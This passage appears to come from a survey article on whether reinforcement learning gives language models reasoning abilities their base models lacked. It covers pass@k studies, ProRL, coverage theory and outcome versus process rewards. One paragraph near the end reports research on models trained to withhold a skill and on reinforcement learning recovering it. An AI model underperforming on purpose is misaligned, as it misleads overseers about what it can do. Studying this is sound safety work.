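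Matching entropy may not restore variety in the final answers, however. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy of the next token and the entropy of the final answers over 32 attempts. In one model, training raised next-token entropy from 0.44 to 0.52 but lowered answer entropy from 1.30 to 0.66. The model became less certain of its wording but much more likely to reach the same answer each time.

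Token limits complicate the comparison in a different way. A base model that is still writing when it reaches the limit scores zero, whether or not it was on course for the right answer. Yang compared 20 released models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with the models they started from, all of which already wrote long reasoning. He divided each change in pass@1 into three parts:

- finishing, which is answering before the limit;
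- reliability, which is being right more often once finished;
- reach, which is solving problems that the starting model finished eight times and got wrong every time.

Eight attempts can miss a problem by bad luck, so Yang subtracts the same quantity measured in the other direction. If $U$ is the set of problems that the starting model got wrong in eight finished attempts, $U'$ is the corresponding set for the trained model, and $n$ is the number of problems, then

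$$\text{reach}=\frac1n\Big(\sum_{q\in U}\text{pass@1}_{\text{trained}}(q)-\sum_{q\in U'}\text{pass@1}_{\text{start}}(q)\Big).$$

With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing answers within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. When the models had enough room to finish, most of the gain came from solving problems more reliably. Solving problems that the base model had not solved added at most 2.1 points on each of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang then checked 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem, and confirmed only five after further sampling and a reading of the solutions.

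Eight attempts is a much weaker search than the 1,024 used by Yue and colleagues. This should make new abilities look more common, but Yang still found very few. His main physics set included only problems that a related model could sometimes solve, which limits how much new ability he could detect, but he found at most 1.8 points of it on an unfiltered set of 671 harder problems.

### Longer training

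Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change the result. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argued that it does. Their recipe, ProRL, trains a distilled Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters for far longer than usual, on logic puzzles and other tasks as well as mathematics. To keep the output varied, it discards unanimous groups, as DAPO does, and adds a KL penalty whose reference model it periodically resets. They reported that the trained model solved some tasks that the starting model had failed on every attempt.

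Wu and colleagues, several of whom had worked on ProRL, then searched the starting model's output much harder. They made 4,096 or 8,192 attempts at each mathematics problem and up to 16,384 at some puzzles, and recorded which model had solved each problem at least once:

| Trained model | Both solved | Only the trained model | Only the starting model | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
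| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Two equally able models would also differ on problems they rarely solve, but the gains and losses would roughly balance. For the ProRL models, the losses outnumber the gains by too much for chance to explain, though chance could account for some of the 48 gains.

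On some puzzles, ProRL's lead over its starting model disappeared with more attempts. On a hard version of graph colouring, ProRL succeeded in 96% of single attempts and its starting model in 12%, but both solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% of problems with one attempt, compared with 4% for the starting model, but with 1,024 attempts it solved 30%, compared with 40%. On three other puzzles, including a planning puzzle called BoxNet, ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested. Of the 48 problems that only version 2 solved, 39 were outside mathematics.

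Longer training can therefore make new problems solvable, but on a narrower range of tasks than ProRL's first results suggested. More training steps also don't reliably make more new problems solvable. Across Yang's 20 models, the number of training steps had a rank correlation of only 0.13 with a stricter version of reach, which ignores problems solved once by luck. At the token limit used in its training, the entire physics gain of ProRL's second version came from finishing more answers.

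Training on someone else's solutions can improve a model's results even when it gets many attempts. Yue and colleagues found that a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. Wu and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with DAPO, a reinforcement learning method, on the same base model and dataset. With one attempt at each Minerva problem, the DAPO model solved 40.8% and the fine-tuned model 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the fine-tuned model solved 66.9%, the base model 63.2%, and the DAPO model only 55.2%. A model can learn methods from worked solutions that it would almost never sample, whereas in reinforcement learning those methods have to appear in its own attempts.

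### Gains on one task and losses on another

Some of the disagreement goes away when results are separated by task. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 mathematics problems, with 8,192 attempts at each of 200 steps. On mathematics, pass@1024 usually fell. On BoxNet, where the Qwen base model rarely succeeded, training only on mathematics raised Qwen's pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change in pass@1024 on a set of programming contests.

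To see what had changed, the group had a language model sort solutions to 240 questions by their basic approach. In 16 attempts per question, the base model used an average of 3.24 approaches and the trained model used 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used an approach that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. In one programming problem, all 16 of the base model's answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's answers used a faster binary search.

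Sixteen attempts are too few to call such a route new. A route that the base model takes 5% of the time will be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time. Cheng and colleagues accordingly explain their results as a shift among existing routes. In their simplified model, training keeps the routes that worked on the training problems and drops the rest, and this preference carries over to related problems. If $S$ is the set of routes that survive and $M$ the set that work on a new problem $x$, the chance of choosing a working route ends at

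$$\frac{\pi_0(S\cap M\mid x)}{\pi_0(S\mid x)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the base model. Suppose the base model takes route A 99% of the time, B 0.98% and C 0.02%, and training drops A. On a problem that only C solves, the chance of success rises from 0.02% to 2%, and pass@1024 from 19% to nearly 100%. On a problem that only A solves, success falls from 99% to zero. In both cases the model has learned no new route.

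This explains both rises and falls in pass@k, depending on where the base model starts and which routes the training problems reward. It fits the rise in pass@32 when Bansal and colleagues trained their early checkpoints directly, without SFT. Two other results are harder to describe as a change of preference alone. In one, a model learned Manufactoria puzzles after 128 failed attempts at each. In the other, a model solved longer chains of string functions after practising pairs. Each model could have had a tiny chance of success before training, but when that chance is too small to measure, it makes little practical difference whether training amplified an ability or created one.

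How researchers choose and present training problems also matters. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning left pass@256 slightly below the base model's on average, while a curriculum designed around the limits of what the base model could solve made some previously unsolved problems solvable. *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning improved pass@k for k up to 1,024, and attributes the difference from earlier results to a different base model and more sampling during training.

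### Coverage: what the base model rarely writes

Theorists have tried to make the idea of "what the base model can sample" exact. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, compare a model $\hat\pi$ with a source of good answers $\pi$. Their coverage profile is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)=\Pr_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right].$$

$\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is the share of good answers that the model writes at least $N$ times less often than the source does. Despite the name, a lower value is better, because it measures what the model misses. Suppose the source always gives one particular right answer to each of 100 problems. The model gives that answer once in 20 attempts on 90 of the problems, and once in a million on the other 10. Its $\mathrm{Cov}_{1000}$ is then 10%, and 1,000 attempts per problem will solve about 90 of the problems.

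Chen and colleagues prove that this quantity determines, up to constant factors, how well a model does when it makes $N$ attempts and a scorer picks the best. They write that the need for some form of coverage is less well understood for training methods such as GRPO.

They also show why next-token prediction can give good coverage even when its loss looks poor. The loss averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, so a few answers to which the model assigns almost no probability can dominate it. Suppose a source gives a rare answer once in 1,000 times. A set of 500 training examples has a 61% chance of not including it, and a model that copies the observed frequencies would then give it a probability of zero. The model's loss on new data would be infinite, even though it misses only 0.1% of the answers. In the group's experiments on a graph task, coverage sometimes got worse while the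 loss kept improving, and coverage predicted pass@k better than the loss did when $k$ was large. Similarly, pass@64 ranked Kang and colleagues' checkpoints better than pass@1 did.

Coverage matters differently for the two costs of reinforcement learning, which are sampling answers and scoring them. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, define the coverage coefficient

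$$C_{\text{cov}}=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^\star(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the base model and $\pi^\star$ is the best model that a KL penalty allows. It is roughly the number of answers one has to draw from the base model before a good one turns up. They prove that any algorithm in their framework must sample at least on the order of

$$\min\{C_{\text{cov}},\;e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\}$$

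answers, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The second term is there because a strong penalty keeps the best allowed model close to the base model, which leaves less to find.

An algorithm can generate many candidate answers and have only the informative ones scored. The number scored can then be far smaller than the number generated, and need not depend on coverage at all. This would help where scoring is expensive, for example when a human expert has to read each answer. Methods that score every answer they sample, such as GRPO, don't get this saving. The proofs assume a simplified model that adjusts the base model's probabilities through a fixed set of features.

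### A cost that can double with every token

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (*Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, 2026) bring the theory closer to ordinary training by analysing variants of REINFORCE. They assume that every problem has one correct response, a sequence of $N$ tokens from a vocabulary of size $k$, and that the outcome reward is 1 only for that sequence. They also assume that some setting of the model's weights scores each correct next token at least $\gamma$ higher than every other token when the preceding tokens are correct.

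Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the base model gives to the correct response. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the number of reward queries needed to raise that probability to $1-\varepsilon$ is of order

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac1\alpha+\frac1\varepsilon\right).$$

The first part arises because the model needs about $1/\gamma^2$ useful updates, only a correct response produces one, and finding a correct response takes about $1/\alpha$ attempts. With a margin $\gamma$ of 0.1, a starting probability $\alpha$ of 1% means on the order of 10,000 attempts, and a probability of one in a million means 100 million. The second part arises because a model that has become accurate makes few mistakes to learn from.

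For the average error over all problems to fall below $\varepsilon$, the relevant $\alpha$ is the probability of a correct answer that the base model exceeds on all but a share $\varepsilon$ of them. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu call this the likelihood quantile. If the base model does no better than random guessing on more than that share, $\alpha$ is about $k^{-N}$ and the amount of training needed is of order $k^N/\gamma^2$. They describe such problems as off the base model's support. They also prove that in the worst case no other algorithm with outcome rewards does much better, and that no method of pre-training on the same examples removes this barrier.

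If a response has 50 tokens and each token has two possible values, there are $2^{50}$ possible sequences, about 1.1 quadrillion. An outcome reward gives all but one of them the same score of zero. Trying them all at a million attempts per second would take 36 years. The worked answers in the 50-bit parity task were the same length, but that model already wrote them in a quarter of its attempts, so training didn't have to search for them.

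If a process reward checks every token as the model writes it, the model can search one position at a time. It tries one token and, if that is wrong, the other, then keeps the correct token and moves to the next position. Finding the whole response takes at most $2\times50=100$ checks. In general, the worst-case bound falls from order $(k^N+1/\varepsilon)/\gamma^2$ to order $(Nk+1/\varepsilon)/\gamma^2$, because the numbers of tokens to try at each position are added rather than multiplied.

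The advantage of a process reward is much smaller when the base model is already competent. If the model gets each of the 50 tokens in a response right 90% of the time, the full response is correct about once in 194 attempts. With a process reward, the model would need about 56 checks.

A simulation shows the same contrast. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu pre-trained a linear model to write 128-token responses to 32 kinds of problem. On four of these, the correct response had a probability below one in a trillion. After 4,000 steps with 1,024 attempts per step, the outcome reward had not improved any of the four, while the process reward had raised their average. They also found that Qwen3-8B and its base model each failed all 64 attempts at some MATH-500 problems. This is weaker support, because a model that fails 64 times might still succeed occasionally.

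Several assumptions limit how far the exponential lower bound applies. The model learns only its final linear layer, so it can't develop new internal features. A mathematics problem usually has many acceptable solutions, not just one. If a million of the $2^{50}$ sequences were correct, random search would need about a billion attempts instead of a quadrillion. The bound is also for the worst-case set of problems. When problems require some of the same skills, success on easy ones can raise $\alpha$ on hard ones before the model has solved any of the hard ones, as happened on the star graphs.

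Using process rewards to get beyond what the base model can sample also assumes that someone can tell for certain whether each partial answer is correct, which is a demanding requirement. Neither the estimated step values on the star graphs nor the share of tests a program passed met it.

The probability $\alpha$ describes what a model writes, which can be much less than what it can do. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues studied models trained to withhold a skill and found that reinforcement learning often recovered it, even when trainers had no demonstrations and could only score answers. Recovery still depends on some early successes, and Clay and colleagues' models had none after they learned to avoid the film quotation.

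### Larger models and larger budgets

The largest models in these comparisons have 32 billion parameters, far fewer than DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 671 billion. The results change somewhat with size. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, ProRL's second version, a smaller model, had a net loss of 127 problems out of 3,404, or 3.7%, while the two models with 14 billion parameters had net losses of 0.5% or less. The models also differed in their starting models and training recipes, so size may not be the reason.

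In Yang's data, reach on physics was between −0.7 and +0.7 points for models with up to 4 billion parameters, and between +0.9 and +1.3 points for those with 7 billion or more. This could be an early sign that larger models gain more, though a different method of judging answers reduced the 32-billion-parameter model's figure from 1.3 points to 0.4.

The relation between attempts and first successes should carry over to larger runs, because it doesn't depend on the size of the model. A run that makes 100 times as many attempts at each problem should have as many early successes on problems that are 100 times less likely to be solved. A stronger base model also starts with a higher chance of solving most problems. Both changes let training start from more problems, so a ceiling measured on a small model after a few hundred steps doesn't apply to a large one. The percentages in these studies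 are even less likely to carry over, since they vary between tasks and training mixtures for a single model.
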